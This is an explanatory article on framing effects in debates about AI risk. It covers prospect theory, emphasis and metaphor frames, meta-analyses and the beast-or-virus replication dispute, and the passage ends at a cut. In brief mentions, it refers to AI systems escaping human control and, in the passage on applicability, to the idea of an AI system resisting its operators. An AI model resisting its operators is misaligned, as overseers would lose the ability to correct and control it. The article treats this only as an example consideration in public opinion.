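# Framing effects in debates about AI risk: how wording, emphasis and analogy shape which problems and plans people take seriously

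## What is a frame, and how does it change a judgement?

To frame an issue is to present it in a way that emphasizes some considerations and leaves others out. Social scientists use the word "frame" both for such a presentation and for a person's own understanding of the issue. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by the presentation, and social scientists have found such effects in surveys, laboratory experiments and election campaigns. For example, people's opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether it is presented as a question of free speech or of public safety. This example comes from *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001), which reviews what the research implies about voters.

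Framing can have a large influence on arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because the largest questions concern events that have not happened and experts disagree about how likely they are. People can present a proposal to halt the development of the most capable systems as a safety measure, a delay to new medicines or a gift to a rival country, and each description has real considerations behind it.

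Four camps do most of the arguing. The first fears existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and thinks that systems more capable than humans may escape human control. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton are among its best-known members. The second stresses present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the power of a few large companies, and many in it regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Its prominent voices include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender. The third, which includes the investor Marc Andreessen, wants faster development. Its members argue that delay means more deaths and less wealth, or that their own country has to stay ahead of its rivals. The fourth expects gradual change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who speak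 for this camp, call AI a normal technology, one that spreads slowly and stays under human control, as electricity did. The camps overlap, so someone can fear extinction, worry about surveillance and still want her own country to build the technology first.

### Definitions

The sociologist Erving Goffman brought the word frame into wide use with *Frame Analysis* (1974), and he credited the anthropologist Gregory Bateson with the idea. In a passage that Druckman quotes, Goffman uses the word for the basic elements he can identify among the "principles of organization which govern events" (at least social ones) and people's involvement in them. In other words, a frame lets a person tell what sort of thing is going on. When someone's eye closes and opens, an onlooker who takes this as a physical event sees a blink, and one who takes it as a social event sees a wink, though the eyelid may have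 moved in the same way. Similarly, when a chatbot gives a false answer, an engineer who sees a software fault will look for its source in the code, while a user who sees a lie will ask about motives.

Psychologists gave the word a narrower sense. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) defined a "decision frame" as the decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies involved in a particular choice. Suppose a minister must decide whether to halt AI development. The acts are the options she sees, perhaps only "halt" and "carry on". The outcomes are the results she counts, such as a disaster avoided or a cure delayed. The contingencies are the events on which those results depend, such as whether other countries halt too. A colleague with the same briefing papers might differ from her on all three. Tversky and Kahneman held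 that the frame depends partly on how the problem is formulated and partly on the decision-maker's norms, habits and personal characteristics.

Neither definition helps much in identifying the frame of a particular newspaper article. For that, media scholars mostly turn to Entman (1993), *Framing*. On his account, to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. The selection can be used to define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American news about foreign affairs. Reporters who used it picked out certain events abroad, such as civil wars, as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side.

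Entman adds that one sentence may perform several of the functions and that many sentences perform none. "Reckless companies are building machines that nobody can control, and governments should stop them" performs all four. So does "Timid regulators are keeping cures from the sick, and governments should get out of the way". A person who disputes only the remedy in either sentence has already accepted its account of the problem, the cause and the moral judgement.

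What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it contains. According to Entman, American elites tacitly agreed before the 1991 Gulf War not to argue for options such as negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. News coverage therefore offered only two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war likely later. Even fair and detailed reporting of the debate between these two positions would not have shown readers a third. Critics who went beyond the two remedies got little publicity and so won few supporters, and politicians therefore felt no pressure to consider other options.

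Entman also warns that a frame in a text won't necessarily influence its audience, because readers bring their own ideas, and an emphasis that clashes with those ideas may make no impression. This is why it helps to distinguish, as Druckman does, between frames in communication and frames in thought. A frame in communication is the words, images and style of presentation that a speaker uses. A frame in thought is a person's understanding of a situation, which shows in what she treats as relevant. A politician who talks about the campaign in terms of jobs and prices is using an economy frame, and a voter who compares the candidates on their economic policies has one in mind, whether or not she heard the speech. A framing effect, strictly, is the influence of the politician's frame on the voter's. Someone who counts how often newspapers call AI development a race is measuring frames in communication,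 and can't tell from the count alone whether any reader has come to think of it as a race.

### Equivalency frames and the disease problem

An equivalency frame is one of two or more wordings that state logically the same facts. For example, an economic programme that leaves 5 per cent of workers unemployed can also be described as leaving 95 per cent employed. Similarly, a forecaster who sees a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe can report a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. Such pairs are useful to researchers because, if people judge the two wordings differently, the cause can't be a difference in the stated facts.

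The best-known example is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. One group of 152 students read that under Program A "200 people will be saved", while Program B offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving no one. In this group, 72 per cent chose A over B. A second group, of 155 students, read the same cover story with the options described differently. Under Program C "400 people will die", while Program D offered a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. In this group, 22 per cent chose C over D.

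Program C is Program A reworded, since saving 200 of 600 people means losing 400, and D is B reworded. All four programs have the same expected result, with 200 people saved and 400 lost. Someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors therefore has no reason to prefer either program under either wording. A cautious person might well prefer the sure option, but should then prefer it under both wordings. Instead, support for the sure option fell by 50 percentage points when the description changed from lives saved to lives lost. Each wording went to a different group of students, so the result doesn't show which individuals would have changed their choice. Tversky and Kahneman reported the same reversal in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians. How well the result has held up since, and whether people who show it are making a mistake, are separate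 questions.

Their explanation was prospect theory, which they had proposed in 1979 as a description of how people actually choose under risk. In the older expected utility theory, a decision-maker multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. In prospect theory, a person first frames the choice, which fixes a reference point, an outcome that she treats as neutral. She then values every other outcome as a gain or a loss from that point. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), which presents a later version of the theory, uses two principles to explain the shape of the function that assigns these values. Diminishing sensitivity means that each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before, so the step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120. Loss aversion means that a loss hurts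 more than an equal gain pleases.

A standard numerical form of the function has both properties:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × |x|^0.88 for losses.

The exponent below 1 produces the diminishing sensitivity, and the factor of 2.25 produces the loss aversion. A reader who sees "will be saved" may take 600 deaths as the reference point, so that each survivor is a gain. Saving 200 people for sure is then worth 200^0.88, or about 106. A one-third chance of saving all 600 is worth a third of 278, or about 93, so the sure option is better. A reader who sees "will die" may instead take no deaths as the reference point, so that each death is a loss. The certain loss of 400 people is then worth −2.25 × 400^0.88, or about −439. A two-thirds chance of losing all 600 is worth two-thirds of −627, or about −418, so the gamble is less bad.

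| Program | Outcome as described | Share choosing it | Value from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 saved for certain | 72% | 106 |
| B | one-third chance that all 600 live, two-thirds that none do | 28% | 93 |
| C | 400 dead for certain | 22% | −439 |
| D | one-third chance of no deaths, two-thirds chance of 600 | 78% | −418 |

The reversal comes from the change of reference point combined with the curvature of the value function. On the gain side, the value of 600 lives is less than three times the value of 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth less than saving 200 for certain. On the loss side, 600 deaths count as less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 certain deaths. Loss aversion does not cause the reversal, because the factor of 2.25 multiplies C and D alike. Without it, the two losses would be about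 195 and 186, in the same order.

The margins are also small, about 14 per cent between A and B and 5 per cent between C and D. The formula gives only the direction of a typical preference, not the share of people who will hold it. The calculation also leaves out the decision weights that replace stated probabilities in the theory. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people underweight moderate and high probabilities, which makes a sure gain more attractive and a sure loss more unattractive. They also cautioned that some people's preferences do not fit the S-shaped curve.

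Loss aversion does matter when a change of label turns a missed gain into a loss. In an example that Tversky and Kahneman take from the economist Richard Thaler, representatives of the credit-card industry asked that any difference between the cash price and the card price be called a cash discount, not a credit-card surcharge. The difference is the same amount under either name, but "discount" implies that the higher card price is normal, so a card user only misses a gain, while "surcharge" implies that the lower cash price is normal, so she takes a loss.

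Outside the laboratory, no one tells people which reference point to use. Tversky and Kahneman write that it is usually the state to which a person has adapted, and sometimes a social norm, an expectation or an aspiration. They describe a bettor who has lost $140 by the last race of the day. If he treats his present position as neutral, a $10 bet on a long shot risks a small loss for a possible gain of $140. If he measures from the start of the day, the same bet is a chance to break even, and he is more likely to take it. By analogy only, a government that thinks it is already behind in AI should be readier to gamble on catching up than one that takes its present position as given. Likewise, a citizen who expects AI to cure diseases will count a halt as a loss, while one without that expectation will see it only as a missed gain.

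A safety measure can also seem more attractive when it is described as eliminating one risk than when it is described as reducing the total risk. Tversky and Kahneman report an unpublished study by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein about a hypothetical vaccine that cut the probability of a disease from 20 to 10 per cent. People found it less attractive when they read that it worked in half of all cases than when they read that it gave full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains, although the remaining risk was the same. Advocates of an AI safeguard face the same choice when they can describe it either as closing off one route to disaster or as lowering the total risk by some fraction.

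Fewer wordings are exactly equivalent than appear to be. Druckman cites surveys from the mid-1970s in which 44 to 48 per cent of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22 per cent would "forbid" it. He accepts such pairs as equivalency frames only if researchers can show that the wordings are logically the same. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman observe that almost none of the large political science literature on framing concerns the equivalency framing of actual problems and possible solutions. This gap limits how far findings from the disease problem apply to disputes about AI, in which the parties hardly ever state the same facts in different words.

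### Emphasis frames and the weighing of considerations

More often, each side picks a different fact to emphasize. An emphasis frame stresses one of several real considerations. Druckman reports work by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault showing that survey respondents tend to support more government spending on the poor when the question presents it as a way to help poor people get ahead, and tend to oppose it when the question presents it as a cause of higher taxes. The spending could easily do both. Because the two questions are not equivalent, a respondent can answer them differently without the inconsistency that choices in the disease problem suggest.

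Political scientists commonly describe what happens here with a weighted sum:

attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is the person's evaluation of the proposal on one consideration, positive or negative. Each w is the weight she gives that consideration. The weights add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. Emphasizing one consideration therefore makes the others count for less, even if the speaker never mentions them.

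An invented example shows how much the weights can do. Suppose a citizen is thinking about a halt to the development of advanced AI, and three considerations bear on it for her. A halt might avoid a catastrophe, which she values at +5. It would delay benefits such as new medicines, at −3. And it would lose her country its lead over a rival, at −5. The numbers are illustrative and come from no survey. If a discussion about safety leads her to weight the considerations at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, her attitude is

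0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × (−3) + 0.2 × (−5) = 3.0 − 0.6 − 1.0 = +1.4,

and she leans towards the halt. If a discussion about national rivalry leads her to weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, it is

0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × (−3) + 0.6 × (−5) = 1.0 − 0.6 − 3.0 = −2.6,

and she opposes it. Her beliefs about what a halt would do are the same in both cases. With the weight on delayed benefits held at 0.2, she changes sides when the weight on catastrophe passes 0.46.

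A frame can change a person's reasons without changing the opinion she gives in a poll. If the citizen's weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so that delayed benefits dominate, her total is −1.8. She opposes the halt, as she did when she was thinking about rivalry, but for a different reason. Druckman describes a real case from Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders's research on affirmative action. White Americans who saw the policy described as an undeserved advantage opposed it largely because of racial considerations, including prejudice. Those who saw it described as reverse discrimination also opposed it, but out of concern for how it might harm them and their group. Such a change of reasons can matter later, because an argument or concession that would answer one objection may not answer the other.

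A speaker cannot simply choose how much weight another person gives a consideration. Dennis Chong and James Druckman's *Framing Theory* (2007) gives three conditions under which a consideration affects an opinion. It must be available, meaning that the person remembers and understands it. It must be accessible, meaning that it comes to mind when she forms her judgement, perhaps because she heard it that morning or hears it often. And she must judge it applicable, meaning relevant and strong enough to count. For example, the idea that an AI system might resist its operators will have little or no weight for someone who has never met it, and a newspaper has to explain the idea, not just allude to it, before she can give it any. The idea will also have little or no weight for someone who knows it well but doesn't think of it while answering a question about jobs, or for someone who has it vividly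 in mind but dismisses it as science fiction.

Applicability explains why strong prior commitments weaken a frame's effect. In AIDS surveys that Entman discusses, a majority supported patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. He remarks that a respondent with a firm civil-liberties philosophy might reject mandatory testing even if the question never mentioned liberty. Such a respondent thinks of liberty without being prompted. A counter-frame, which is a frame that opposes one already in circulation, brings the other side to mind for people who would not have thought of it themselves.

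Equivalency and emphasis effects can be hard to tell apart. In an experiment that Druckman reviews, 36 per cent of Americans agreed that the United States should let Communist reporters in to send home the news as they saw it. The figure was 73 per cent among people who had just been asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. The question about Communist reporters was worded identically for both groups, which suggests an equivalency effect. Druckman prefers to class it as an emphasis effect, because the earlier question brought a new consideration to mind, the norm of treating both sides alike.

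### Metaphorical frames

A metaphorical frame describes one thing in terms of another. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that metaphor is primarily a part of ordinary thinking rather than an ornament of style. People understand an abstract or unfamiliar domain by applying the structure of one they know better. English speakers, for example, talk about argument as war when they speak of attacking positions, defending claims, and winning or losing. The mapping also guides what they do, since a person who treats a discussion as war looks for weak points instead of common ground. Every such mapping highlights the features that the two domains share and hides the rest, as the war metaphor hides the cooperative side of an argument.

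Describing AI development as a race turns companies or countries into runners, technical progress into distance along a track, and caution into a loss of speed. A listener who accepts this comparison can conclude, without anyone saying so, that there is one winner, that the order of arrival matters more than the runners' condition on arrival, and that whoever stops will lose. Whether these conclusions hold for AI is an empirical question, but a listener may accept them along with the word "race" without noticing.

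Metaphors fit the weighted sum less neatly than plain emphasis does. Stressing safety raises the weight of a consideration already on the list, but comparing AI to nuclear weapons may add items, such as inspection and arms-control treaties, that the audience had not connected with software. The comparison may also change the values, if it convinces people that an accident would be worse than they had supposed.

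### Framing and persuasion

This faces a difficulty that also affects emphasis frames. Researchers often use "persuasion" for a change in beliefs or evaluations (v in the formula) and "framing" for a change in weights (w). Suppose the citizen in the invented example doubts that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If a campaigner convinces her that it could, he has persuaded her. If she already believed it and he gets her to treat it as the main question, he has framed the issue.

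Changing how much weight someone gives a consideration differs in theory from changing what she believes about it, but researchers who record only people's final attitudes cannot tell the two apart, because both can produce the same total. The citizen who was thinking about rivalry moved from opposition, at −2.6, to support, at +1.4, when her weights shifted towards catastrophe. She would also reach +1.4 with her original weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 if someone persuaded her that the rival would halt too and that her country would come out slightly ahead. Her value for the lead would then rise from −5 to about +1.7, making the sum 1.0 − 0.6 + 1.0.

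The same sentence can also affect listeners differently. "A halt would hand the lead to China" reminds some listeners of what they already thought and gives others new information. The choice of emphasis is itself a kind of evidence. If a newspaper that a reader trusts gives its front page to the danger of AI and a paragraph to the benefits, she may reasonably infer that its editors consider the danger serious, and revise her own estimate of it. In a review of the research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that framing is a natural and unavoidable part of communication, and that framing effects are a sensible response to messages that convey different information. They describe cognitive and emotional mechanisms as well as social-pragmatic ones, in which listeners draw inferences from a speaker's decision to put things one way rather than another. On this view,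 even logically equivalent wordings may carry different messages. For example, a doctor who speaks of a 90 per cent survival rate sounds more hopeful than one who speaks of 10 per cent mortality.

Experimenters can partly distinguish a change in how much weight people give a consideration from a change in what they believe. They can ask participants separately how likely an outcome is, how good or bad it would be and how much it matters to their opinion, before and after they read the message. If only the ratings of importance change, a change in weights is the better explanation. Experimenters can also use only considerations that participants already know, so that there is less to learn from the message. Neither method is fully reliable, because people are poor at reporting their own weights and a question about catastrophe can itself bring catastrophe to mind. Critics of framing research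 have complained that its common designs cannot separate framing from persuasion or from simply providing information. The problem is probably worse for AI than for taxes or welfare, because many of the considerations are still new to much of the public, and people are likely to learn about a consideration from the same message that stresses it.

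## How large are framing effects, and how long do they last?

Researchers have measured framing effects in several hundred experiments, and the results range from large to undetectable. The size of the effect depends largely on the type of frame, whether anyone offers a counter-frame, and how soon afterwards researchers question people.

Because experimenters use different questions and scales, they often convert their results into a common unit, Cohen's d:

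d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how far individual answers typically lie from the average. Suppose two groups read different articles and then rate their support for a halt to AI development from 1 to 7. If one group averages 4.3, the other averages 4.0 and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.3 / 1.5, or 0.2. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the two groups' answers overlap heavily. If answers follow a bell curve and d is 0.5, about 69 per cent of the group with the higher average will score above the other group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the articles made no difference.

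### Equivalent wordings

Tversky and Kahneman's two wordings of the disease problem produced a gap of 50 percentage points in support for the sure option. Later researchers have confirmed the effect but usually find a gap about half that size.

*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) collects the main estimates, several of them from meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies. Kühberger's own 1998 meta-analysis covered more than 100 studies with about 30,000 participants and found an average effect size of d = 0.31. In 2018, he and Steiger repeated and extended the analysis, this time correcting for publication bias, the tendency of studies without statistically significant results to stay unpublished, which can inflate the published average. Their corrected estimate was 0.52. Because the correction raised the estimate, Kühberger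 infers that publication bias has not inflated the effects reported in this literature.

Large replications support him. In the 2014 Many Labs project, Richard Klein and colleagues ran the disease problem and other well-known experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and counted every result, significant or not. They found a d of 0.60 for the disease problem. Im and Chen (2022), whom Kühberger also cites, found an effect of 0.61 among more than 100,000 people in 49 countries, using a closely related measure for differences between percentages. Tversky and Kahneman's original result is about 1.05 on that measure.

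Across more than 40 studies of problems like the disease problem, 63 per cent of participants chose the sure option when it was worded as a gain and 41 per cent when it was worded as a loss. DeKay and colleagues (2022) varied what was at stake (human lives, money, animals or crops), the amounts, the probabilities and the order of the options, and found an average gap of about 26 percentage points. In the 2018 meta-analysis, though, the effect size ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on the task and the design, so no single figure fits every equivalency frame.

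These results concern choices between a sure option and a gamble, and they don't support the common advice among campaigners that warning people about losses works better than telling them about gains. Researchers who compare "you will benefit if you act" with "you will suffer if you don't" have found effects of about 0.10 on how persuasive people find a message, and Kühberger thinks the evidence for any effect is weak.

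### Political messages

Emphasis frames are closer to what people encounter in arguments about AI. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing. Across contexts, they found medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were small in the more realistic experiments, in which participants were exposed to competing frames.

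The difference between attitudes and behaviour is plausible, because giving an opinion on a questionnaire takes little effort, while voting, donating or going to a meeting takes time or money. The effect can also shrink before anyone has to act. Kühberger reports a meta-analysis of 25 studies about food in which describing a product by its benefits had a large effect on attitudes (d = 0.82) but almost none on what people intended to do (d = 0.05). A poll taken just after people read an article about AI therefore measures the kind of response that a frame changes most easily.

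Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that political elites can influence citizens by framing issues, but only within limits, and that citizens seem more competent than some scholars have supposed. The first conclusion follows fairly directly from the figures, but the second also assumes that people resist framing for good reasons rather than out of stubbornness, which would produce the same figures.

### Beast or virus: a dispute about one metaphor

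The sharpest disagreement about replication concerns metaphorical frames. It began when Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked 485 students to read a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and half read that it was a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same crime statistics. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

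Thibodeau and Boroditsky had already asked 28 other people how to deal with a literal beast or virus. Those who imagined a beast wanted to hunt it down and kill or cage it, while those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. The students' answers about crime followed the same pattern. Of those who had read crime described as a beast, 74 per cent proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 per cent of those who had read it described as a virus. The rest proposed social reforms such as better schools or less poverty. Only 3 per cent named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most, and nearly all the others pointed to the statistics.

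In four further experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky examined how the metaphor worked. Changing only the word "beast" to "virus" in the opening sentence produced a similar gap. The gap disappeared when participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, which suggests that the words matter only when people apply them to crime. The metaphor also influenced what people wanted to investigate next when it came at the beginning of the report, but it had no detectable effect at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret the information that follows.

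In a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) gave participants a fixed list of policies and still found an effect. For *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) repeated the fixed-list version and added a control group, who read that crime was a "problem". They also wrote a second version of the report without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could extend either metaphor. In two of their four experiments, they asked about policy both before and after participants read the report.

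None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. The first three had about 250 participants each, and Steen and colleagues calculated that each had less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a small effect. They therefore ran a fourth with 1,026. They scored each person's two preferred policies from 0, if both were reforms, to 2, if both were enforcement. The averages were 1.05 after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem". In the experiments that also asked for people's preferences before they read the report, people moved towards enforcement after reading it, whichever version they read. In the American one the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Steen and colleagues suggest that the information about crime, rather than the metaphor, changed people's minds. However, the first question was about large American cities in general and the second about Addison, so part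 of the rise may come from that difference.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that Steen and colleagues had misclassified one policy, developing neighbourhood watch programmes. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had themselves classed it as enforcement, based on ratings from 2011. In 2014 they asked 242 people to rate it again, from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement. The average had fallen from 59 to 37, so they now counted it as reform. Using the new classification, they combined the fourth experiment with a new one of their own, looked only at each person's first choice, and found a small effect in the predicted direction.

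| Experiment | Task | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, first | propose a solution; several metaphorical phrases | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, second | propose a solution; one metaphorical word | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, third | propose a solution; synonym task, no metaphor | 64% | 65% |
| 2011, fourth | choose what to investigate; metaphor first | 40% | 22% |
| 2011, fifth | choose what to investigate; metaphor last | 31% | 36% |
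| 2014 data combined | choose among five policies; watch counted as enforcement | 54% | 61% |
| 2014 data combined | choose among five policies; watch counted as reform | 34% | 30% |
| 2015, two options | choose police patrols or education reform | 61% | 53% |

The combined data support or contradict the original claim depending on how one policy is classified. The newer ratings are a good reason to prefer the second classification, but a result that depends so heavily on one coding decision is weak evidence. Some details also fit the theory badly. People who had read about a beast were somewhat more likely than the others to choose economic programmes, which the theory links to the virus.

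To avoid the problem of classification, Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran another experiment with 521 people and only two options, police patrols and education reform. The two groups differed by 7.6 points in the predicted direction. They report the result as statistically significant because more than half of all answers (54.4 per cent) matched the metaphor. A direct comparison of the two groups is less conclusive, since the difference has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way.

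In 2011 the two researchers had stressed that a metaphor could divide people more than party did. In the new experiment, 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats chose patrols. That 22-point gap was nearly three times the gap between people given different metaphors.

An independent team also reported the beast-or-virus effect among German speakers, in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) combined 91 studies, with a total of 34,783 participants, in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*. They distinguished metaphorical words, such as "under fire" in a report about the euro crisis, from metaphorical concepts, such as treating an election as a contest of strategies, even without military language. Both influenced beliefs and attitudes more than non-metaphorical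 frames did, and concepts had the larger effect.

A report built around a concept usually differs from its alternative in much more than one word. A journalist who treats an election as a contest will probably write about polls and tactics and leave out policy, and this difference in content may explain some of the larger effect. The finding suggests that an article about AI organized around who is ahead would have more influence than a neutral article that uses the word "race" once. The crime experiments suggest that a single metaphorical word most likely has a small effect, probably well below the 18 points found in the first experiment, and possibly none.

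### Competition, credibility and prior opinions

Most of these experiments showed each participant only one side. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman gave adults and students different combinations of frames about a plan to manage urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They classed each frame as strong or weak based on how persuasive other people had rated it beforehand. Strong frames on opposite sides tended to offset each other, while a strong frame usually influenced opinion more than a weak one, even when participants saw the weak one more often.

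In the weighted sum, two frames that offset each other leave a person close to the position her own values imply, which need not be neutral. Suppose the citizen in the earlier example, who scored a halt at +1.4 or −2.6 depending on the frame, hears both arguments and gives catastrophe and rivalry a weight of 0.4 each, with 0.2 left for delayed benefits. Her score is then 2.0 − 2.0 − 0.6, or −0.6.

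Competing frames can also weaken equivalency effects. Kühberger describes an experiment in which Druckman worded the sure option in the disease problem both ways, telling participants that 200 people would be saved and 400 would die. The framing effect disappeared, but it isn't clear whether this was because participants read both the positive and negative descriptions or because they saw both numbers.

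Framing effects also depend on whether people trust the speaker. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman told some participants that an article about a Ku Klux Klan rally came from the New York Times, and others that it came from the National Enquirer, a tabloid. Whether the article emphasized free speech or public safety affected opinions only when people thought it came from the Times. He found the same pattern when he attributed statements about aid to the poor to either the former general Colin Powell or the talk-show host Jerry Springer. The same warning about AI may therefore influence one audience and have no effect on another that distrusts the speaker.

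People with settled opinions are harder to persuade, particularly during a real campaign. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey experiment run during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Frames and party cues moved voters further towards the position of the party they already supported, whichever side the frame favoured. A frame in such a debate may therefore strengthen existing divisions without winning anyone over.

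General intelligence and careful thinking seem to protect people from framing effects less than one might expect. In some experiments, people who have to think hard about a choice show smaller effects, but Kühberger finds no consistent relation between a person's usual style of thinking and their susceptibility to framing in problems about risk. Skill with numbers also makes little difference.

### How long an effect lasts

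Most experimenters ask for opinions within minutes of showing the frame, so they measure the effect near its peak. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman gave people competing messages either together or separated by days or weeks. Messages received together offset each other, as in earlier studies. When the messages were separated, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the first had faded.

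Suppose, using invented numbers, that an article raises a reader's support for a halt by 0.4 points and that half of this effect disappears every week. After two weeks, 0.1 points remain. If an equally persuasive article on the other side then lowers her support by 0.4 points, she ends up 0.3 points below where she began. If she had read both articles on the same day, her support would not have changed. The order and timing of arguments can therefore affect an opinion even when both sides are equally persuasive.

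Chong and Druckman found an exception among people who evaluated the information carefully as they received it. These people had more stable attitudes and gave more weight to the earlier messages. They can keep a first impression even after forgetting the argument that produced it. The same may be true of some readers who form a view on AI early and follow the subject closely, though these experiments were about other issues.

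### Criticisms of the research

Critics object that many emphasis frames also supply new facts, which again makes framing hard to separate from persuasion. In a 2015 working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus argue that information changes opinions more than emphasis does. Experimenters can reduce the problem by giving every group the same facts, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did with the crime statistics. The combined effect is enough for predicting how readers will respond to an article, but the objection is serious for a theory of framing, because the large effects may come mostly from the facts.

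It is also hard to find neutral wording for a control group. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out that the word "problem", which Steen and colleagues used as a neutral alternative, also differs from "beast" and "virus" in vividness and in how serious it makes crime seem. There may be no completely neutral description, in which case researchers can compare one frame with another but can't tell how far either has moved people from an unframed opinion.

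In a typical experiment, participants have to read a text that they might skip at home, and they usually see it once. The small effects that Amsalem and Zoizner found when frames competed suggest that simple experiments overstate how much a message does in public debate. Experiments can also understate a frame's influence, a problem Druckman and Leeper discussed in a 2012 article on "pretreatment". If participants have already met a frame many times, one more exposure may change little, even if the earlier exposures changed a great deal. Someone who has read for years that countries are racing to build AI might not respond to the word "race" in an experiment, but this would be little evidence of how she came to think of AI in that way.

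Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The risk is lower when each person sees only one version and can't compare it with another. Few participants in the crime experiments named the metaphor as an influence, and in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's later analysis, those who could recall it were no more likely than the others to choose a policy that matched it. Steen and colleagues worried that asking for opinions before the report could also influence answers, so they dropped that question from their last two experiments and still found no effect of the metaphor.

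Publication bias is a smaller concern for the disease problem than for metaphors because the disease problem has large replications. Brugman and colleagues included dissertations and conference papers to find results that journals had not published, which helps, but they could not include experiments that nobody wrote up.

Researchers use "frame" and "framing effect" in different senses. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers published between 1997 and 2007, of which about 60 per cent concerned emphasis frames and about 20 per cent equivalency frames. An average over both kinds would describe neither well. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an effect. Kühberger imagines an experiment in which 10 of 30 people choose the sure option when it is worded as a gain and 3 of 30 when it is worded as a loss. The difference is significant, but most people in both groups prefer the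 gamble, whereas Tversky and Kahneman found that the wording reversed the majority's choice. Likewise, in the first Addison experiment, fewer students favoured enforcement after reading about a virus than after reading about a beast, but most did in both groups. Reports that a frame "changed people's views" often don't say whether it changed which view was more popular.

### What to expect of one message

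When people also hear the other side of a debate, one reasonably persuasive message can be expected to shift opinion by a d of about 0.2 immediately after they read it. This is a rough judgement, based on the small effects that Amsalem and Zoizner found when people saw competing frames and on Cohen's value for a small effect. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly divided, a d of 0.2 would raise support from 50 to about 58 per cent. The effect will probably be smaller if the message differs from its alternative by only one word, if the audience distrusts the speaker or if most people have already taken sides. It will also shrink over the following days or weeks, and the message will probably have little or no measurable effect on what people do.

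## Which frames and analogies compete in the AI debate?

Experimenters usually write the frames they test. To learn which frames people use in their own arguments about AI, researchers have analysed newspapers and online posts, interviewed people in the industry, compared manifestos and collected analogies. Their lists of frames differ, partly because they use "frame" to mean anything from a recurring topic to a complete story about the future.

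### Topics in newspapers and on Twitter

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, gathered 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.39 million posts by verified accounts on Twitter (now X) from 2018 to April 2023. Every text contained at least one term such as "artificial intelligence", "chatbot" or "autonomous vehicle". Because a long article may mention AI only in passing, they analysed only the sentences close to those terms, about 84 words per article.

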